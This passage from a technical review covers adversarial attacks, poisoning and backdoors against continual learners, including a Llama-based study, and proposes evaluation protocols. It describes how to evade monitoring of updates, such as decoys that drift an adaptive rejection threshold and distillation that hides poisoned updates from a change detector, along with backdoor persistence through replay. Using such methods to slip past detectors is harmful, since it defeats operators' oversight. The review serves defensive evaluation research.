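| Co²L's loss and distillation | 58.9 | 65.6 | 74.3 |
| New loss, Co²L's distillation | 63.7 | 70.5 | 74.8 |
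| New loss, new distillation | 69.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Without distillation, the new loss was no better than the old one. Fixed prototypes gave the clusters target positions but didn't keep the old clusters there. With distillation, the new loss was better by about ten points with no stored images and by one point with 500.

"No memory" seems to describe only the encoder's training. Dang and colleagues explain that the classifier trains on images from the current task and a limited number from each old class. The operator therefore still has to keep some old images, which an attacker could corrupt.

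They tested no attacks, and one part of their loss could make poisoning worse. It multiplies each positive's term by (1 − c)^γ, where c is that positive's share of the total similarity. This gives more weight to images far from the rest of their class. With γ at 4, the value used for CIFAR-100, a positive with a 10% share gets a weight of 0.66 and one with a 90% share gets 0.0001. A mislabelled image usually starts far from its labelled class, so it would receive some of the largest weights.

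### Leaving room for classes that have not arrived

Fixed prototypes also let a learner reserve feature space for future classes. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in RARL, which has to recognise known classes, reject unknown ones and later learn the classes it rejected. RARL tries to arrange the features so that unknown inputs are easier to separate, whereas the earlier novelty detectors mostly adjusted a threshold.

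RARL sets up as many evenly spaced prototypes as the features have dimensions and assigns one to each class as it arrives. Earlier methods pushed known classes away from the unused prototypes. RARL leaves the unused prototypes out of its loss so that features of unknown classes can lie near them.

RARL builds virtual classes near the boundaries to clear the gaps between known classes. Each virtual image is a blend in which a real image has half the weight and the other classes in the batch share the other half equally. The virtual classes have their own trainable prototypes, and the loss pushes real images away from the virtual class built from them.

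Yang and colleagues started with 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest in seven updates. The unknown test images always came from the classes due to arrive next. Averaged over all stages, RARL classified 62.6% of known images correctly and had an AUC of 66.8% for detecting unknown ones. The strongest alternative, LUCIR, scored 57.2% and 64.2%. After the final update, RARL's AUC was 61.7%, only slightly above the 61.2% for another method, WA.

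In the ablation, adding the loss that separates real and virtual images lowered the combined score for classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones, from 70.1% to 69.1% in the first task and from 45.9% to 45.7% on average. Yang and colleagues explain that the loss packed the features too tightly and left too little room for unknown classes. A correction that weakens the push between classes raised the scores to 71.7% and 46.1%. The differences in the averages are small, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

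Their results also don't match their conclusion that including unused prototypes in the loss hurts the detection of unknown classes in the first task. The version that included them scored 68.7% there, and the version that left them out scored 67.8%.

They didn't test attacks, and the virtual images are a poor substitute for attacked ones because a blend looks very different from the original image.

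### Spreading features and flattening the loss

Xiao and Lyu (2024) come closer to a defence in *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning* with Robust Continual Learning (RCL), a method that aims to limit the damage from outliers in the training data. They argue that outliers speed up forgetting because the loss pushes old classes down too hard, the same reason Mi and colleagues gave for attacked images.

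RCL builds on DFGP, a descendant of the gradient projection method GPM. It picks two images at random, xᵢ and xⱼ, blends them into a third, x̃, and adds the loss

$$L_{\text{ua}}=\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde x)\rVert^{\alpha}+\lVert f(x_j)-f(\tilde x)\rVert^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here f gives the features, and t and α are fixed settings. The uniformity term, on the left, is smallest when the features of different images are far apart, so minimising it spreads them over the whole feature space. The alignment terms, on the right, pull each image towards the blend.

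The alignment loss doesn't use labels, although Xiao and Lyu describe it as bringing images of the same class together. In a task with ten equally common classes, about nine in ten random pairs contain images from different classes. The uniformity term pushes images apart even when they belong to the same class. Any tightening of classes therefore has to come mainly from the ordinary classification loss, which RCL keeps.

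The method also protects against changes to the weights. At each training step, it finds the small weight change that raises the loss most:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_W L}{\lVert\nabla_W L\rVert}$$

The radius ρ sets the size of the change. RCL calculates the gradient at W + v̂ instead of at the current weights W, which steers training towards regions where the loss is flat. It then restricts the update as GPM does. Before each task, it also adds trainable random noise to the weights.

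Xiao and Lyu measured robustness with FGSM, the single-step attack. The table shows their strongest setting, a change of 0.01 per pixel.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, FGSM | miniImageNet, clean | miniImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 73.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 25.8 |
| DFGP | 74.1 | 59.2 | 69.9 | 31.6 |
| RCL | 75.4 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 58.6 |

RCL lost much less accuracy than the other methods on miniImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it lost 13.4 points, only slightly less than DFGP's 14.9. The strongest setting was a change of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual limit. The next strongest setting, 0.001, is a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

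The results cover FGSM but not PGD or AutoAttack, so they can't establish whether the method is robust. The network was also probably told which task each image came from, since EWC scored 68.8% on CIFAR-100 in this comparison, while van de Ven and colleagues measured 8.2% for it in the class-incremental setting.

The ablation measured only clean accuracy. Adding uniformity and alignment to DFGP raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.1% to 75.2%, and adding the random weight noise instead raised it to 74.5%. DFGP already used worst-case weight changes, so the ablation doesn't show their effect. No experiment shows which part produced the large gain under attack on miniImageNet. Xiao and Lyu set out to solve the problem of deliberate outliers in the training data, but they didn't add any to test their method.

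### Stopping the features from becoming too tight

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvCL, a method for language models that includes a penalty on excessive tightness. AdvCL controls how close features are to prototypes, though it doesn't use a contrastive loss. Each prototype is a running average over a whole task, such as classifying news articles, rather than a single class.

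- Intra-Smooth is adversarial training on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It perturbs a quarter of each batch in the direction that raises the loss most.
- Proto-Clip penalises a text whose similarity to the current task's prototype exceeds 0.8. The penalty grows with the square of the excess, so a similarity of 0.9 costs four times as much as one of 0.85.
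- Inter-Align perturbs embeddings so that the text's features move towards the previous task's prototype, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway.

Liu and colleagues trained a small part of the language model Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in turn. Four were classification tasks and two involved writing summaries or headlines. The scores average accuracy on the classification tasks and word overlap with a reference text on the writing tasks. The scores under attack are also averaged over five types of perturbation.

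| Model | Score, no attack | Score under attack | Forgetting under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.2 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| With Intra-Smooth | 55.9 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| With Proto-Clip | 55.3 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| With Inter-Align | 55.4 | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| With all three (AdvCL) | 56.6 | 44.2 | 2.8 |
| Replay | 55.6 | 40.9 | 3.9 |
| Replay with Intra-Smooth | 57.9 | 45.8 | 2.6 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain. Intra-Smooth alone added 5.8 of the 6.8 points that the full system gained under attack. Intra-Smooth with replay of just 2% of the old examples did better than AdvCL in all three columns.

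The two parts that control how features are arranged had mixed effects. Proto-Clip lowered plain fine-tuning's score under attack by 1.2 points but raised EWC's by 1.4. Inter-Align raised the score by 1.9 points in the main test, but lowered it from 32.3 to 30.2 when Liu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks and tested against PGD.

Someone who can only type text also couldn't produce most of the perturbations. Four of the five, one of them random noise, changed the embeddings directly. When Liu and colleagues looked up the nearest real word to each embedding after a one-step attack with the same limit, they always got the original word back. The fifth changed the text itself, by replacing words with synonyms or adding typing errors, but the averages don't show how AdvCL did against it.

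### A contrastive learner under poisoning

All these tests altered inputs after training. The closest evidence on poisoned training data comes from Kang and colleagues, who also tested attacks designed by a language model on OrCo, a few-shot learner that uses a contrastive loss. OrCo's average accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 67.4% to 19.1%. The 19.1% is probably a mistake, since the accuracies listed for the individual stages average 21.5%, but the difference hardly matters.

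The three other learners in the comparison did about as badly as OrCo, so its contrastive training gave it no visible protection. Because the learners differ in many other ways, the experiment can't show whether the contrastive loss helped slightly, hurt or made no difference.

The example on a line shows why tight clusters might not be enough. Suppose class B has only five training images, all with features at 4, and an attacker moves some of those features to 0, the centre of class A.

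| Poisoned images of B | Boundary | Error on A, standard deviation 1 | Error on A, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.5% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 21% | 5.5% |

When clusters are tight, a small shift in the boundary adds very few errors. But with three poisoned images, even the tighter class has a higher error than the looser one had before the attack. If the attacker moves all five images, the two prototypes coincide and the classifier can't separate the classes, however tight they are.

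### Can clustering make a backdoor last longer?

Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that contrastive learning could make backdoors more persistent. They focus on networks of sensors and other connected devices, whose models keep updating on data that an attacker may be able to alter at the source.

The contrastive loss pulls a poisoned example strongly towards the class of its false label. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a cat and labels it "dog". If the picture's similarity is 0.2 to a dog in the batch and 0.8 to a cat, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 is about 6.0, compared with 0.002 for the well-placed anchor in the first example. The encoder can reduce this loss by responding to the trigger, which moves the picture into the dog cluster. The backdoor is then in the encoder, so replacing the classifier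 on top may not remove it.

If the picture enters the replay memory, later updates train on it again. Relation distillation then preserves the similarity between triggered pictures and dogs along with all the legitimate ones. Alfous and Kuniyilh expect this combination to preserve a backdoor longer than ordinary continual learning does, because an ordinary learner's features can drift as long as its outputs stay the same.

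The argument is plausible, but they report no experiments. In their table, they rate contrastive continual learners as having "strong" replay amplification and "high" embedding persistence, based on judgement rather than measurement. To test the argument directly, one could plant the same backdoor in two learners that differ only in their loss, then compare how often the trigger still works after several clean tasks.

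If a contrastive learner has already merged triggered images with the rest of their class, a filter that clusters the learner's own features may miss them. The frozen network that Lin and colleagues use for their filter avoids this problem.

Some of the remedies that Alfous and Kuniyilh propose work against the aims of contrastive continual learning. These include penalising small, very tight groups of features and weakening distillation so that the learner can forget a backdoor. They tested neither, and weakening distillation could reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Dang and colleagues, removing distillation altogether lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 53.6% without a memory, and from 72.6% to 53.6% with 200 stored images.

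## Testing the defences against attackers who know them

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers that propose a defence "are quickly shown to be incorrect", partly because security is hard to test. A convincing test starts with a statement of what the attacker knows and can change. For a continual learner, that includes which versions of the model the attacker has, which updates they can poison, and whether they know how the rejection threshold changes.

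The test also needs an adaptive attack. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should design it only after the defence is final, and may also use knowledge of any later version. A continual learner changes with every update, so testing one version gives little assurance about the next.

### Standard attacks and adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 published defences and got past all of them. Most of the original papers included adaptive attacks, but researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many defences had several parts, and attacking one or two of them was often enough.

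AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, needs no such tailoring. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if the network's logits are all multiplied by a constant.
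- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack searches at random using only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they succeed on 70 images, so the true figure is at most 30%.

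Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

An attack tailored to a defence can do more damage than a standard one. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and ran it on 24 defences. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The program partly automates the design of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued nobody could automate. However, it can only combine the parts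 that its designers gave it.

AutoAttack also tests one fixed model. It doesn't include attacks that poison an update, shift a threshold or evade a filter, so a good score covers only part of what an attacker can do to a continual learner.

### Measuring robustness after every task

Let R_{t,i} be the accuracy under attack on task i after the model has learned task t. With T tasks, the final average robust accuracy and the robust forgetting are

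$$\bar R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i},\qquad F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{i,i}-R_{T,i}\right)$$

Cho and colleagues report the second quantity with its sign reversed, as robust backward transfer. The table gives made-up results for three tasks.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 60 | – | – |
| After learning task 2 | 45 | 54 | – |
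| After learning task 3 | 30 | 42 | 48 |

The final average is (30 + 42 + 48)/3 = 40%. Task 1 has lost 30 points since the model learned it and task 2 has lost 12, so robust forgetting is 21 points.

A model may show low forgetting partly because it had little accuracy to lose, as was the case for FLAIR. Forgetting also misses attacks on tasks the model has yet to learn, such as those Kluss and Bunzel studied. If poison in task 2 cuts robust accuracy on task 3 from 48% to 12%, the final average falls to 28%, but forgetting stays at 21 points. The drop would appear in the figures along the diagonal, which measure accuracy on each task just after the model learned it.

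Cho and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task. Most of the methods they compared with FLAIR lost all of it once they had learned another task. EWC kept some, but its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.7%, the lowest of all the methods without a memory.

### Counting refusals as well as mistakes

If a defence can refuse inputs, its robust accuracy depends on which refusals count as failures. The usual measure, which Tramèr also uses, counts a refusal as a failure only when the input is unaltered. Chen and colleagues propose a stricter measure with an adjustable setting, α, between 0 and 1. It also counts a refusal as a failure when the input has been changed by up to αε, where ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. For larger changes, only a wrong answer counts as a failure.

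For example, suppose that out of 100 images:

- the defence classifies 40 correctly whatever the attacker does;
- it refuses another 30, but only after changes larger than half the limit;
- it refuses 10 after smaller changes and 5 with no change at all;
- the attacker can make it misclassify the other 15.

Robust accuracy is then 80% with α at 0, 70% with α at 0.5 and 40% with α at 1. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve. CCAT, the defence that refused nearly every slightly altered digit, scored 75.5% with α at 0 and a limit of 0.4, but it could have scored at most 0.7% with α at 0.05.

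A continual learner needs this curve for each class after every update, because resetting the threshold can move most false rejections onto one class without changing the average false-rejection rate.

### Attacks prepared on an earlier version

An attacker may have an old copy of a model but no access to the current one. Kim and Lee tested whether adversarial examples made with the old copy also fool the current model. They split MNIST into five stages of two classes and CIFAR-100 into ten stages of ten. They saved the model after each stage, used each saved copy to alter test images of the classes it had been trained on, and tested the final model on those images. They limited the size of the alterations to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-100.

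They tested four replay methods without any defence: iCaRL, ER-ACE, its close relative ER-AML, and GDumb, which normally trains a new network from scratch on its memory at each stage. The success rate is the share of images that the final model classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies after the attack.

| Attack success on the final CIFAR-100 model (%) | Made with version 1 | Version 5 | Version 9 | Final version |
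|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, PGD | 70.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| GDumb, PGD | 70.6 | 71.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| ER-ACE, PGD | 84.0 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| ER-AML, PGD | 73.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| iCaRL, AutoAttack | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| GDumb, AutoAttack | 11.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE, AutoAttack | 44.3 | 36.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML, AutoAttack | 27.3 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

With PGD, a model nine updates old was nearly as useful to the attacker as the current one. FGSM gave similar results. However, the columns cover different images because version 1 had been trained on only ten classes. That may be why ER-ACE was slightly more vulnerable to attacks made using version 1 than to direct attacks.

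AutoAttack was the strongest attack when run directly on the current model, but usually the weakest when its images were made on an old model and then used against the current one. It stops as soon as it fools the model it is attacking, and its FAB component is designed to stay close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can make the attack fail. PGD tends to push images further past the boundary. A defender who uses only AutoAttack to test attacks made on old versions could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

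On MNIST, attacks from iCaRL's first version succeeded 77.4% of the time with all three methods, compared with 95.3% for direct attacks. For the other three learners, attacks from the first version succeeded less than 9% of the time, but even direct attacks succeeded less than 19%. The rate for direct attacks is suspiciously low for undefended networks, given how easily FGSM fooled a simple MNIST classifier in early tests by Goodfellow and colleagues.

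### Why the old attacks still work

Kim and Lee give two explanations. The first is that successive versions are similar, so the same change to an image pushes it towards the boundary in both. On MNIST, they compared each old version's weights and features with those of the final version. Attacks carried over better from the more similar versions. But each learner provides only four old versions, and similarity and attack success both rise as the versions get closer in time, so the correlation is weak evidence that similarity makes attacks carry over.

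Similarity also can't explain why attacks work better in one direction. Attacks from version 4 of iCaRL fooled version 5 in 94.1% of cases, while the reverse attacks succeeded in only 84.3%. The other three learners showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

The second explanation is that the model gradually becomes less robust. Kim and Lee measured how steeply the loss changes with the input, and how sharply it curves as the last layer's weights change. Both grew from stage to stage on MNIST. They conclude that the model's versions are vulnerable in the same directions, and that a later version is more sensitive along those directions because it has to fit more classes into the same space.

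Attacks can also carry over between models that inherit no weights from each other. PGD attacks made on GDumb's first version worked well on later versions, even though GDumb normally retrains from scratch. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks made on one copy of a detector still worked, though less well, on a copy trained with a different random seed. When the attacker trained several copies and fooled them all at once, the attack was almost as effective as one made directly on the target. An attacker with several saved versions of a continual learner could try the same thing, but Kim and Lee did not test this.

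### What adversarial training leaves open

Kim and Lee repeated the CIFAR-100 test on TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+, which all train on attacked images. The three defences reduced the success rates, but FGSM attacks made with version 9 still succeeded nearly 50% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% against the undefended learners.

Cho and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with direct attacks. With 2,000 stored images, FLAIR classified 38.7% of CIFAR-100 images correctly when they were clean and 17.0% under PGD, so PGD succeeded on about 56% of the images that FLAIR had classified correctly. The same calculation gives about 53% for FLAIR+ and 72% for TABA. The two studies may have used different settings, but a single-step attack made with an old version of the model seems to do nearly as much damage to the better defences as a 20-step attack on the current version.

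Adversarial training may make an old version of a continual learner more useful to an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models transfer to other models significantly better than those made with ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have tested this between versions of the same continual learner. A direct test would make adversarial examples with two old versions, one trained adversarially and one not, and use both sets to attack the same final model.

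### Targeted attacks fade, but can last longer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, found that some attacks stop working after the model is updated. They studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model chooses one particular wrong class. With a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, learning just 30 classes significantly reduced the success of existing attacks.

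This is compatible with Kim and Lee's findings, because their attacks were untargeted and any wrong label counted as a success. Suppose two classes lie on a line, with means at 0 for A and 4 for B. An attacker moves an A point from 0.8 to 2.5, and the classifier labels it B. If the learner then adds class C with its mean at 2, everything between 1 and 3 becomes C. The altered point is still misclassified, so an untargeted attack succeeds, but an attack that needs the label B now fails. New classes give an untargeted attacker more wrong labels to aim for, but they can take space from the class a targeted attacker has chosen.

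Liu and colleagues also designed a longer-lasting attack called SAE. The attacker has the first version of the model and the names of all the classes it will learn, but none of its training data. SAE produces a single pattern meant to make the model classify any image as the target class. An attack based only on the first model tends to exploit quirks that later updates remove, so SAE also uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. It adjusts the altered images to match the target class's name more closely and the other names less. SAE uses public images but leaves out those that already resemble the target.

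The table shows the success rate averaged over all ten versions of each model, ten target classes and nine continual-learning methods.

| Average success of targeted attacks (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MIFGSM, using only the first model's gradients | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| UnivIntruder, an earlier attack that uses CLIP | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| SAE | 50.1 | 29.7 |

These averages include the first version, which the attacker has. Excluding that version, SAE's average success was 35.5%. Results also varied by target, from 18% for "cloud" to 87% for "bicycle" across five of the learning methods on CIFAR-100.

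The main tests allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the limit that Kim and Lee used. Average success on "skyscraper", one of the easier targets, fell from 77% to 54% when Liu and colleagues halved the limit to 16/255. Adversarial training reduced SAE's success on the same target from 71% to 41% against iCaRL, and from 62% to 51% against another learner, Foster. It also lowered each learner's clean accuracy by about 13 points.

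Methods that reduce forgetting may also help the attack persist. On CIFAR-100, SAE averaged 9.4% against a learner with no such method, but between 36% and 85% against the other eight. Liu and colleagues suspect that the learner without one forgets the target class along with everything else.

### A test for each kind of defence

Testing an adaptive threshold with a short burst of attacks isn't enough, because the threshold also has to withstand slow drift. Suppose a system uses the quantile-tracking rule described earlier, which aims to refuse 5% of inputs, and an attacker sends decoys so suspicious that the system always refuses them but still counts them as legitimate when it updates the threshold. If decoys make up 4% of the traffic, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.3, where the system refuses only about 1% of everything else. An attack input with a score of 2.2 then gets through,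 even though the overall refusal rate settles back at 5%. If decoys make up 5% or more, the threshold keeps rising until it reaches their scores.

A good test would therefore vary the attacker's share of the traffic and run until the threshold settles. It would measure how many attacks get through and how many legitimate inputs are refused, and compare both with the results from a fixed threshold.

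The important case for old–new consistency is a poisoned earlier model. A tester could poison one task, train on several clean ones, and measure how much of the damage remains after each. Half of the runs should drop the constraint as soon as the poisoned task ends. Pawlak and colleagues strengthened LwF's penalty during the poisoned task as well as later ones, so their results don't separate how much the poison affects the model at first from how long the effect lasts. The test should also include attacks made against old versions, since a constraint that keeps versions alike could help those attacks work on newer ones.

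Testing a contrastive loss requires an attack that moves features from one cluster to another. Without one, a test can overstate robustness, as happened with a related defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains a network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class, then chooses the class with the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the tests by Croce and Hein, the cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 89.5%, but AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to zero.

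Tramèr and colleagues explain the difference. The network's highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. At that distance, the wrong classes have a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer normally rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy loss gives the attacker almost no gradient to follow. They attacked the features directly instead, by minimising

$$L_j(x')=\lVert g(x')-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

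for each wrong class j in turn, where g gives the features and μ is the class centre. This left accuracy below 0.5%. The same attack suits any learner that classifies by prototypes, and a tester should repeat it after each update, because every new prototype gives the attacker another place to move an image.

### When defences interfere with each other

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) sorts pairs of defences into those that conflict, those that work together and those that nobody has tried. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) automated such tests in *Landseer*. They surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working in a common system, and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. The outcome depended on the stage at which each defence acts and the order of defences within a stage. They trained each model on a fixed dataset, so the results don't cover a sequence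 of updates.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. One likely reason is that the extra defence makes the gradients misleading. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* says that small replay memories may have the same effect.

Protection against evasion can also conflict with protection against backdoors. Some experiments found that networks became easier to backdoor as they became more robust to small changes to their inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the outcome depends on the kind of change used in training. Training on spatially altered images gave notable protection against common backdoors triggered by a small patch.

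An adversarially trained model may need a rejection rule with a different goal. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that such models classify more than half of attacked inputs correctly on CIFAR-10. Refusing every attacked input would discard those correct answers, so the paper recommends refusing inputs that the model is likely to misclassify.

No study seems to have measured how the three kinds of defence interact in a continual learner, so this paragraph relies on reasoning. A consistency constraint or contrastive loss could weaken a filter by making features smoother. Suppose legitimate features have a standard deviation of 1, the filter rejects anything more than two standard deviations from the class mean, and a poisoned example lies 5 units from that mean. If smoothing brings the example to 1.5 units but shrinks the standard deviation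 only to 0.9, the new cut-off is 1.8 and the example gets through. If the standard deviation instead shrinks to 0.3, the cut-off falls to 0.6 and the filter still rejects the example. The filter therefore fails only when smoothing shrinks the poisoned example's distance from the mean much more than it shrinks the normal spread, and finding out whether this has happened requires recalculating the cut-off.

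A consistency constraint such as distillation could similarly hide a poisoned task from a detector that measures how much an update changes the network. If distillation halves every change, a detector whose threshold was set without distillation would miss poisoned tasks it used to catch. An operator could avoid this by resetting the threshold with distillation on, unless distillation reduces the changes from poisoned data more than those from clean data.

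To find such effects, a tester would run the learner with neither defence, with each one alone and with both, and design a separate attack for each case. The tester may also need to combine attacks. Kim and Lee note that poisoning, backdoors and evasion could occur together, whereas Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no new kind of attack. In a continual learner, an attacker could use poisoned updates to loosen a threshold and then send an evasion input that the original threshold would have rejected.
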